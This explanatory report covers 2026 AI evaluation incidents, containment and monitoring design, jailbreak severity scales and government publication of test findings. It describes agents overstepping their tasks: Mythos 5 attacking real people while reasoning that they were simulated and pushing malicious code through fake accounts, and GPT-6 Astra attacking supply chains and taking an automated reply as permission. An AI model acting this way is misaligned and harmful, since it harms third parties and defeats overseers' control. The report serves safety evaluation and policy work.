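UK AISI disclosed the incident on August 4, a week after the alert. It named the models and published a technical report. It had already told GitHub, where the agent posted the code, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had interacted with.

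### Whether the model thought its targets were real

In August, UK AISI could not say when, if ever, the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

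In the rebuilt version the targets really were simulated, so the model reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. In July, the same kind of reasoning was wrong, and real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

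### What UK AISI changed

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1 it announced, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its evaluation activity. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, had supported the work. The changes were:

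- Tighter controls on internet access. The August plan was to build detailed network controls into the cyber ranges and to make staff justify internet access instead of granting it by default.
- Monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- A review of how the institute designs evaluations and their environments. Designers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and should check that the task is solvable in the intended way.

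Open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

UK AISI described all this as a first phase, and it covers only "most" evaluation activity. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. The audit is important because internet access had been standard and earlier tests also lacked purpose-built monitoring.

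### Incidents in the developers' own tests

Most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 began with a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four, all in cyber evaluations built by one partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI described the same kind of fault in tests run by Irregular, the security company that had worked with UK AISI on its March study. Meta's incident also happened in an environment that Irregular operated, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. Two other cases did not involve Irregular. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's own ExploitGym test, and an incident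 with the Chinese model Kimi happened in an evaluation run by a firm called Frontier Security. In UK AISI's case, by contrast with the misconfigurations, staff had opened the connection on purpose.

When a government site hires a contractor, its own staff should check from inside the sandbox, before each set of runs, that they can't connect to anything outside it, because a contract that requires a closed network doesn't guarantee one. Several developers may use the same contractor, so one fault can affect tests of several companies' models.

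The Anthropic cases also show how hard it is to find an incident afterwards. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January 2026, which was discovered only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further case as severe. UK AISI's general monitoring, which was not built to detect such incidents, produced an alert within about three days.

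### What a secure site needs

The safest test network has no route to the outside. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move to offline environments for training and testing. Engineers then have to copy in every tool and document an agent might need, which slows setup, and a missing tool can make a capable model look incapable. The agent also can't look things up online as a real attacker would. Evaluators can compromise by allowing a short list of approved connections, but they don't agree on when a test justifies this. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-deployment evaluations.

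Evaluators have to monitor any connections that remain. They can monitor network traffic, or they can monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning. Traffic is a cruder signal, but it doesn't depend on the agent describing its behaviour honestly, and it revealed the July incident. Reading the reasoning may become less useful, because UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. False alarms from live monitoring slow testing by interrupting runs, and long runs need someone on call at night. The test also becomes less realistic if the monitor blocks an action that a real victim's defences would have missed.

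Evaluators should give agents only passwords and keys made for the exercise, and these should stop working when the run ends. The test loses little realism if engineers plant fake passwords for the agent to find, as an intruder might find real ones on a careless company's network. Staff should wipe the cyber range between runs so that one agent can't use what another has left, though resetting a large range takes time.

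A site also needs a way to stop every run at once, and a person on duty who may use it without asking a manager. UK AISI's hour was quick for a human team, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so software should cut the connection first and people should investigate afterwards. Stopping runs can distort the results, because staff will tend to stop the runs in which the model acts most aggressively. If evaluators count these runs as failures, an aggressive model's score will be too low, so they should report stopped runs separately.

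Staff need a written rule for reporting incidents and near misses that specifies whom to tell, starting with the people affected, and how soon. Reporting takes staff time and may embarrass a developer whose cooperation is voluntary, but it does not make a test less realistic.

Some tests, such as secret cyber tests, need a classified room, which is cut off from ordinary networks, so the agent has no access to the live internet. This is probably the slowest arrangement. The developer has to supply a copy of the model or an approved secure connection to it, and a company engineer without a clearance can't come in to fix a fault.

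### The price in realism

An agent that finds no internet connection, planted passwords and a freshly wiped network has good reason to suspect a test. That suspicion may make it behave better, but it may also make it behave worse if it concludes that nobody real can get hurt, as Mythos 5 often did.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are more aware of being evaluated.

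Simulations can reveal dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In September, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that tamper with software other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A clean result would have been harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Test recognition distorts measurements of hacking ability less, so evaluators can probably reserve the laborious work of making a simulation convincing for tests of how a model behaves.

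### When the evaluator is at fault

UK AISI's staff investigated the institute's own incident by reconstructing what had happened. The institute published the study, by Järviniemi and colleagues, on October 23, the same day as Anthropic's separate analysis. Neither organization is neutral, since UK AISI looks better if the model was mainly to blame and Anthropic looks better if the test was. Because their interests differ, it helps to have both accounts.

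The institute also intended to have an independent review by METR, and in August the two were still working out its scope. METR has relevant experience from investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. But it has no legal power to demand records from a government body, and it depends on developers, including Anthropic, for access to the models it evaluates.

Aviation has a better arrangement. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is separate from the aviation regulator, can compel evidence, and looks for causes instead of assigning blame. No comparable body seems to exist for AI tests. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the British government's October plans for AI security include new incident response and changes to legislation. The government could conveniently create such a body as part of those plans.

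In the United States, the Commerce Department's inspector general could examine a failure at CAISI, but would probably need to borrow technical experts, many of whom work for the developers or for CAISI. If a classified test at the NSA went wrong, the agency's inspector general could investigate, and the findings might well remain secret.

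## How does a reviewer decide whether a finding is serious or minor?

After a test, a reviewer has to decide how much the results matter. Suppose a tester reports that a jailbreak worked in 9 of 10 tries. Another team can check that number by repeating the tries. But if a reviewer rates the jailbreak "minor", repeating the tries won't show whether the rating is right, because the rating depends on things the test didn't measure.

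A reviewer considers what the model's output enables and who could use it. A working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is far more useful to an attacker than a general description of the flaw. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model's danger depends on whether its user is a beginner, a specialist, a well-equipped organisation or a government programme, because some of them already have part of what they need. The reviewer also has to know what these users could do without the model.

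Two reviewers can accept the same result of 9 out of 10 and still disagree about whether the finding is serious. One may be thinking of teenagers who could never have written the exploit themselves, and the other of a foreign intelligence service that already has better ones. Unless both write down their assumptions about who would use the exploit, they can't tell why they disagree.

### Anthropic's draft scale

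On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks. It was developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Within days, Anthropic expanded the criteria into a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which applies only to hacking.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
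| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise an attacker still needs, and ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models they need. A jailbreak that produces many exploits, most of them useless, scores lower on capability gain because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the useful ones.

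The reviewer adds the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and records CJS-0.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think the danger is greater, but they can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the weakness will take a long time to fix, if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other open findings, or if the output is especially dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

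*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack that appears in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Ratings on this scale can also change over time. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have given attackers something no other tool offered. Today scanners detect it, so the same output offers no capability gain and rates CJS-0. A rating is therefore hard to interpret later unless it includes a date and a list of the tools the reviewer compared the model with.

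Adding the scores can give a serious finding a low rating. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a public, easy and broad jailbreak that barely helps an attacker would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A confidential one that takes great skill to use, but lets an attacker find a devastating flaw in a single program, could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. A sensible reviewer would raise the second rating, but it would then depend mostly on the reviewer's judgement rather than the formula.

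### The CNAS scheme

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published a different scheme on June 26 in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It also has four axes, but they are not limited to hacking.

| Axis | Least serious | Most serious |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works for a single prompt | Works for many prompts across several domains |
| Depth | Works in a single exchange | Works while the model acts as an agent over a long task |
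| Unlocks | Low-severity or already available capabilities | Severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team can reproduce it | The prompt is openly available |

Some findings fall between serious and minor, such as a jailbreak that works for many prompts in one domain, or one that lasts through a conversation but not a long task.

CNAS doesn't attach numbers to these steps or give a formula for combining them. It wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for reported jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each one, try variants of it, test it on other developers' models and then judge its severity. The government's response would depend on that judgement and could range from a patch, through identity checks for users, to an end to public access.

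### One finding under both schemes

In an invented example, a government tester discovers that a paragraph disguised as a maintenance request makes an unreleased model look for flaws in a program and write code to exploit them. The paragraph works in 9 of 10 tries, on five common types of flaw, and keeps working when the model runs as an agent for hours. Anyone could paste it in. The tester has told only the developer. Two older, publicly available models produce the same exploits.

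Under Anthropic's draft, the finding is CJS-0 because the capability gain is zero, whatever the other scores would have been. Under the CNAS scheme, the finding is in the middle for universality, at the top for depth, and at the bottom for unlocks and diffusion, so a reviewer could reasonably call it minor or moderate.

Suppose the tester tries one more program, and the new model exploits a flaw that both older models miss. The reviewer raises the score for capability gain to 2. For illustration, assume again that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and that levels 1 to 4 each cover four points of the total score.

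| | Before the extra test | After it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: capability gain** | 0 | 2 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 4 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 |
| Result | CJS-0, informational | 9 points: CJS-3, high |
| **CNAS: universality** | Middle | Middle |
| Depth | Highest | Highest |
| Unlocks | Lowest | Middle |
| Diffusion | Lowest | Lowest |
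| Result | Minor or moderate, by judgement | Moderate or serious, by judgement |

One extra flaw moves the finding from CJS-0, the bottom of Anthropic's scale, to the second-highest level. The size of the jump depends on the assumed bands, but the rating is likely to rise whenever a broad, easy jailbreak goes from no capability gain to some. A reviewer can score all four axes even when the first, capability gain, is zero, so that readers can see that the CJS-0 rating depended entirely on the comparison with older models.

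Unlike the CNAS scheme, Anthropic's has no separate axis for whether a jailbreak lasts through an agent's long task, although a reviewer could consider this under capability gain. The CNAS scheme covers the skill an attacker needs only partly, under diffusion, rather than on a separate axis.

### What became of the drafts

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because Anthropic is a member and the criteria are close to its own, the proposal probably grew out of the June draft.

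CAISI, the NSA and UK AISI don't seem to have publicly adopted any of these schemes, though the NSA could have a classified one. Representatives of NIST and the NSA are among the founding members of a broader OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Their membership doesn't commit either agency to using the system. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

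UK AISI staff have described jailbreaks by the effort they take. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, a researcher at the institute, reported that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. These times are useful for comparing safeguards, but once someone has found a jailbreak, others may be able to copy it in seconds.

The forum's proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns against relying on such a score alone, because it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores and now uses a decision framework that includes such facts. Jailbreaks raise the same problem, because a technique that fools a customer-service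 chatbot matters much more if the model behind it can change a company's live systems. A reviewer working before release may not know how customers will use the model, so the rating should state which uses the reviewer assumed.

### "Weaker models can do the same"

Reviewers often face the argument that a jailbreak is minor because weaker models can produce the same output. Anthropic made this argument about the Fable 5 jailbreak, and so did dozens of security practitioners in an open letter described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

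A reviewer has good reason to rate a finding as minor if a weaker model can do the same job about as reliably and cheaply, and attackers can easily get that model. Blocking the stronger model would then hinder attackers little and may hurt defenders, who need help to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. The best comparison is with an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded it can keep using it whatever the developer does.

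A model "can" do a task whether it succeeds once in 50 tries or nine times in ten. The reviewer should therefore compare models' success rates and costs, not just whether each model ever succeeded.

The comparison models may also be unsafe. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four frontier models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a jailbroken Fable 5 offers only what a jailbroken Grok 4.5 already offers, the Fable 5 jailbreak adds little risk. But the developers of Grok and Gemini could make the same argument by pointing to each other's models. Each would be right about its own model, and attackers would keep access to both.

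*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, found that several measure risk relative to their competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. 0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* score takes account of how many models and vendors a technique affects, so a weakness that several companies share counts as more severe. A government reviewer needs to know both how widespread a problem is, which 0DIN measures, and how much one jailbreak adds to it, which Anthropic measures, because an agency can ask several developers to fix the same weakness.

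A small sample can mislead too. Suppose a weaker model reproduces all five exploits in a report. By the same reasoning as for a run of failures, the lower bound for its true success rate on similar tasks is:

0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

The model might fail on almost half of similar tasks, and the five tasks may also be unusually easy. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research on Fable 5, said the research used open-source code with known vulnerabilities. If every model can find those, the test can't show how the models differ at finding unknown ones.

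Finally, the technique may work for worse requests than the one in the report. A tester might stop at a harmless demonstration, out of caution or because it proves the point. A reviewer can then tell from the weaker models' results that this output is harmless, but not what else the jailbreak would unlock. Before calling the finding minor, the reviewer should have someone try the jailbreak on requests the developer clearly means to block, and in longer agent tasks. According to CNAS, which cites Fable 5's model card, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. A reviewer who rated it on the first day would have seen a much more limited technique.

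### How minor findings add up

Developers use several layers of safeguards, so a finding can look minor because another layer still works. Suppose a classifier lets 1% of harmful requests through, and the model's trained refusals fail on 1% of those. If the layers fail independently, the share of requests that gets past both is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

One tester finds wording that gets half of all harmful requests past the classifier. The refusals still stop almost all of them, so the share that succeeds is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or one in 200. Another tester finds a way to make the refusals fail half the time. With the classifier working normally, that also gives one in 200. If an attacker can combine the two techniques in one prompt, the share becomes:

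0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or one in four

Each reviewer could have given a low rating in good faith. SecureBio's early result on GPT-6.2 Astra was about this sort of weakness. The trained refusals sometimes failed, but the classifiers still protected ordinary users.

Findings can also combine across the steps of an attack. One jailbreak may help only with mapping a network, another with writing an exploit and a third with hiding the intrusion. None enables a whole attack alone, but an attacker who has all three may need little else. Anthropic's draft allows a higher rating in such cases, but a reviewer can apply it only if they know about the other findings. When separate teams test the classifier, the model and the agent tools, someone has to review the open findings together.

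Minor findings can also accumulate from one model to the next. Suppose each new model makes a beginner 1.2 times as likely to complete an attack as the previous model did, and reviewers call each increase minor. After five models, the beginner is about 2.5 times (1.2^5) as likely to succeed as at the start. Reviewers can miss this rise if they compare each model only with the latest tools, rather than with what was available at a fixed date. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. Reviewers can reasonably use the latest tools to judge what one jailbreak adds and a fixed date to judge how much the total risk has changed.

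### Two errors with unequal costs

A reviewer can rate a finding's severity too low or too high. These errors rarely do equal harm, so the rating more likely to be correct isn't always the safer one to act on.

Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being serious. If it is serious and nobody acts, attackers will cause $500 million of damage. A short delay and a better classifier would prevent all of that damage and cost $20 million, whether or not the finding is serious.

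Treat it as minor: 0.10 × $500 million = $50 million expected loss

Treat it as serious: $20 million

Acting is cheaper, even though the finding is probably minor. With these figures, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the finding is serious exceeds 4% ($20 million ÷ $500 million).

The answer changes if officials respond to a "serious" rating by taking the model off the market, even though the evidence is the same. If withdrawing the model costs $300 million, it is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds 60%. A reviewer who knows that officials will overreact may be tempted to lower the rating, which is one reason to keep the rating separate from the decision about how to respond.

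More testing is often better than either choice. Suppose another week of tests costs $2 million and settles the question before any attacker finds the jailbreak. The developer then pays the $20 million only if the finding is serious:

$2 million + 0.10 × $20 million = $4 million

All these figures are invented, and real estimates of the damage could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, the example suggests that a reviewer doesn't need to believe a finding is serious to ask for another test. It also gives some support to Anthropic's rule that discretion can only raise a rating. But if reviewers raise every doubtful finding to "high", developers can't tell which to fix first, and wider blocking takes useful tools away from defenders.

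### Who benefits from a high or low rating?

Developers have a reason to prefer low ratings, because a delay costs them money while an attack mostly harms other people. They also often make the judgement themselves. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), companies decide when a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders who find a jailbreak may have no formal way to report it, because most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, because researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. The programme doesn't pay them.

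A testing agency has reasons both to understate and to overstate how serious a finding is. CAISI depends on developers' cooperation, which a harsh rating could damage, but a serious finding helps it justify its budget. Its duty to promote American AI could lead it to rate American models more leniently than Chinese ones.

A rival company may gain if a high severity rating delays a competitor's model, but it would prefer a low rating if its own model has the same weakness. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, and the company also helped draft the severity scale. That doesn't make the report wrong, but other people should check the rating.

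Elected officials may want a low rating for a company they support, or a high one for a company they dislike. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic raised questions about its motives for restricting Fable 5. Warner, a Democrat, belongs to the opposing party and so has political interests of his own. Outside experts can also have interests in the outcome. Moussouris received the research from Anthropic, and the people who signed the open letter use such models in their work. But their claim about weaker models is easy to test, whatever their motives.

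Whoever controls the severity scale can influence every rating. Resilient Cyber compares AI developers running the scale to software companies scoring flaws in their own products, and suggests that OWASP run it instead. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project, so he isn't neutral. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would instead have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies set common hazard levels for AI within six months. That would shift influence from the companies to the government.

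An agency can limit these conflicts even without a perfect scale by choosing the comparison models and scoring rules before anyone sees the results, and by having two reviewers from different organisations rate each finding separately. If one rates a finding "minor" and the other "serious", officials should see both ratings and the assumptions behind them rather than an average.

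## How are findings written down, and who gets to read them?

A reviewer's rating helps an official only if the official also gets the reasons for it. The finding may pass through several documents before it reaches the official, and different people write these documents for different readers.

### Six documents from one evaluation

The table shows a typical sequence for a voluntary government test. Practice varies, and an agency may merge two documents or skip one.

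| Document | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who reads it | What usually drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run logs | Software, automatically | Ideally nobody | Evaluators | Little, if the logging works |
| Reviewer's notes | The specialist who read the logs | The specialist and close colleagues | The test team | Most of the uneventful runs |
| Report to the developer | The test team | The agency's managers | The developer's safety and security staff | Secret test questions, doubts the team has settled |
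| Briefing for officials | Managers or policy staff | Every office that has to approve it | Ministers, White House staff, other agencies | Methods, number of attempts, many caveats |
| Passage in the system card | The developer, sometimes using the evaluators' text | The developer | Anyone | Details that could help an attacker, smaller findings |
| Public report | The agency | Its managers, and the developer if an agreement allows it | Anyone | Confidential information, working attack methods |

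Run logs can be far too long for anyone to read in full, so reviewers search them with software. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used AI scanners to find revealing passages in the model's reasoning, then chose by hand which ones to print. Those passages show what the model did but not how often. To measure frequency, the researchers used AI judges and had people check the judges' marking.

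Reviewers often first explain in their notes why a finding matters or doesn't. For example, a specialist might write that a model got into a network only because the engineers had left a password in an obvious place. If the later documents give only a rating, that explanation appears only in the notes.

The report to the developer has to be detailed, because engineers need the exact prompts to reproduce a fault. The engineers may then fix the fault before the evaluators finish writing. SecureBio described both the early weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra and the update that removed it. A report on only the final version would not have shown that the weakness had existed.

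Briefings on the American cyber tests may be classified. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote in a 2026 letter released by his office that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. If so, a company may not learn everything the government has concluded about its own model.

Public documents can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A change log at the top describes the revision. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 is marked as updated on August 12, almost three weeks after its release, but does not list the changes.

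### What a reader needs to know

To judge a finding, a reader needs to know the exact model version, the evaluators' access, the tasks, the number of attempts, the baselines, the uncertainty in the result, the test's limits and the reasons for the conclusion.

NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". Its draft guidance from that month covers automated benchmarks, and its November draft covers uplift. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025, deals more directly with how to report tests of dangerous abilities. It started with chemical and biological benchmarks, so evaluators have to adapt it for cyber tests.

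The eight items above are a reasonable checklist for all of these tests. The table applies them to the GPT-6 Astra report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and the joint report on Kimi K3.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Kimi K3 (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Named model, at its highest reasoning setting | Compressed version that Z.ai itself seems to offer users | Named model |
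| Access | Full written reasoning, cyber classifiers off | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own cloud servers | Limited by a hosting set-up that the report doesn't explain |
| Tasks | 100 simulated scenarios, with five examples | Nine ability benchmarks, plus security and safeguard tests | One exploit benchmark and one cyber range |
| Attempts | Five per scenario, up to 200 turns each | Not stated beside the main scores | Ten on the cyber range |
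| Baselines | Two older OpenAI models | American and Chinese models | GLM-5.2 and leading American models |
| Uncertainty | Calls its rates a lower bound | Error margins | 95% intervals |
| Main limit | The model may have recognised the simulation | Jailbreak tests used prompts only | The range had no active defenders |
| Reasons | Results and example transcripts | Results beside the developer's own claims | Results and a comparison with real networks |

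All three reports are informative, and CAISI's is especially useful on how the tests were set up. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and the American models had their classifiers switched off for the ability tests but kept their trained refusals. CAISI also printed Z.ai's claims next to its own results. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private coding benchmark.

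Reports are harder to compare with one another. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint report by UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24% on the same benchmark, without explaining the difference. GLM-5.2 still scored lower than Kimi K3, so the joint report's conclusion holds. But someone who compared a later model's score with the older figure could mistake a change in the test for progress in AI.

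The date on a report's cover can also be misleading. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8, but it gives Z.ai's stock-market value "as of July 17", the day CAISI released the report. Somebody evidently edited the text after July 8, if only to update that figure.

### UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release and published its own account on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI's system card. The account consists of a short summary, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), and the full technical report by Souly and colleagues.

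The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would behave as some agents had in the summer's incidents. They gave it difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated all the responses to its commands, so GPT-6 Astra could not reach any real system. Most runs began with a summary of work the agent had supposedly already done, so the researchers could study a late stage of a long task without running all of it.

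GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

On the ten scenarios that had produced the most misbehaviour in early tests, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers also told the model to treat everything they had not expressly permitted as off limits, the number fell to 4 of 49.

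On the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. Software always sent the same reply, which told the model to continue using its best judgement. GPT-6 Astra treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after stating in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

The researchers chose the ten scenarios for the trouble they caused, so the figures from them aren't general rates. The 29% doesn't estimate how often the model would attack someone in ordinary use either, because the scenarios were meant to provoke this behaviour and OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. Souly and colleagues also think that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have caused some of the attacks. They conclude that the model "may attempt" harmful actions and may do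 so more often than earlier OpenAI models, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

UK AISI has itself published other evaluations of American models, including reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a November 2025 account of alignment tests that used a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Whose findings appear in system cards

Transformer claims that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities from UK AISI and none from CAISI. The Center for a New American Security partly corroborates this, citing Fable 5's card for a jailbreak that UK AISI had developed. The claim about CAISI is based only on Transformer's reading of the cards.

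If that reading is right, part of the explanation may be that any findings came too late for the card. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced it offline on June 12. Anthropic had released Fable 5 that same week.

Transformer goes further and writes that UK AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook, which the cards alone can't establish.

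### The June 2026 instruction to stop publishing

In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a website section about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why, Transformer reported. In June, the White House turned to CAISI's reports.

On June 9, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

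The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold a working attack or details of an unfixed weakness, but a much weaker reason to withhold benchmark scores for a Chinese model that anyone can download.

A dispute over responsibilities may also have played a part. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Reuters later relayed a report that in about April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to help manage CAISI. If that is correct, one of the people who stopped CAISI's reports was already helping to run it.

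The White House did not explain the decision. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

In his June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd supported the NSA's role in protecting critical infrastructure, but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow them to keep sensitive results secret.

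In the August 13 letter to Lutnick, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published, Representative Ro Khanna also asked why officials had blocked the reports and why CAISI had removed the information about its testing agreements. He objected that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study these subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

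The GLM-5.2 report supports Khanna's complaint about propaganda. It covers general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but has no section on censorship or political content. The omission doesn't necessarily go against the plan, because the words "as appropriate" let officials withhold such findings.

Khanna asked for answers by September 1. It is unclear whether he or Budd received a written reply. In November, the White House did not respond to specific questions from the Associated Press about the office.

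### What CAISI has published since

CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, less than six weeks after the Journal's story and three weeks after Budd's letter. It is unknown whether the letter had any influence. More publications followed, according to NIST's list.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese open-weight model |
| July 23 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | Chinese model, shortly before its planned open-weight release |
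| September 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese open-weight model |
| Between mid-September and late November | Practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing | Guidance |
| November 24 | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance |

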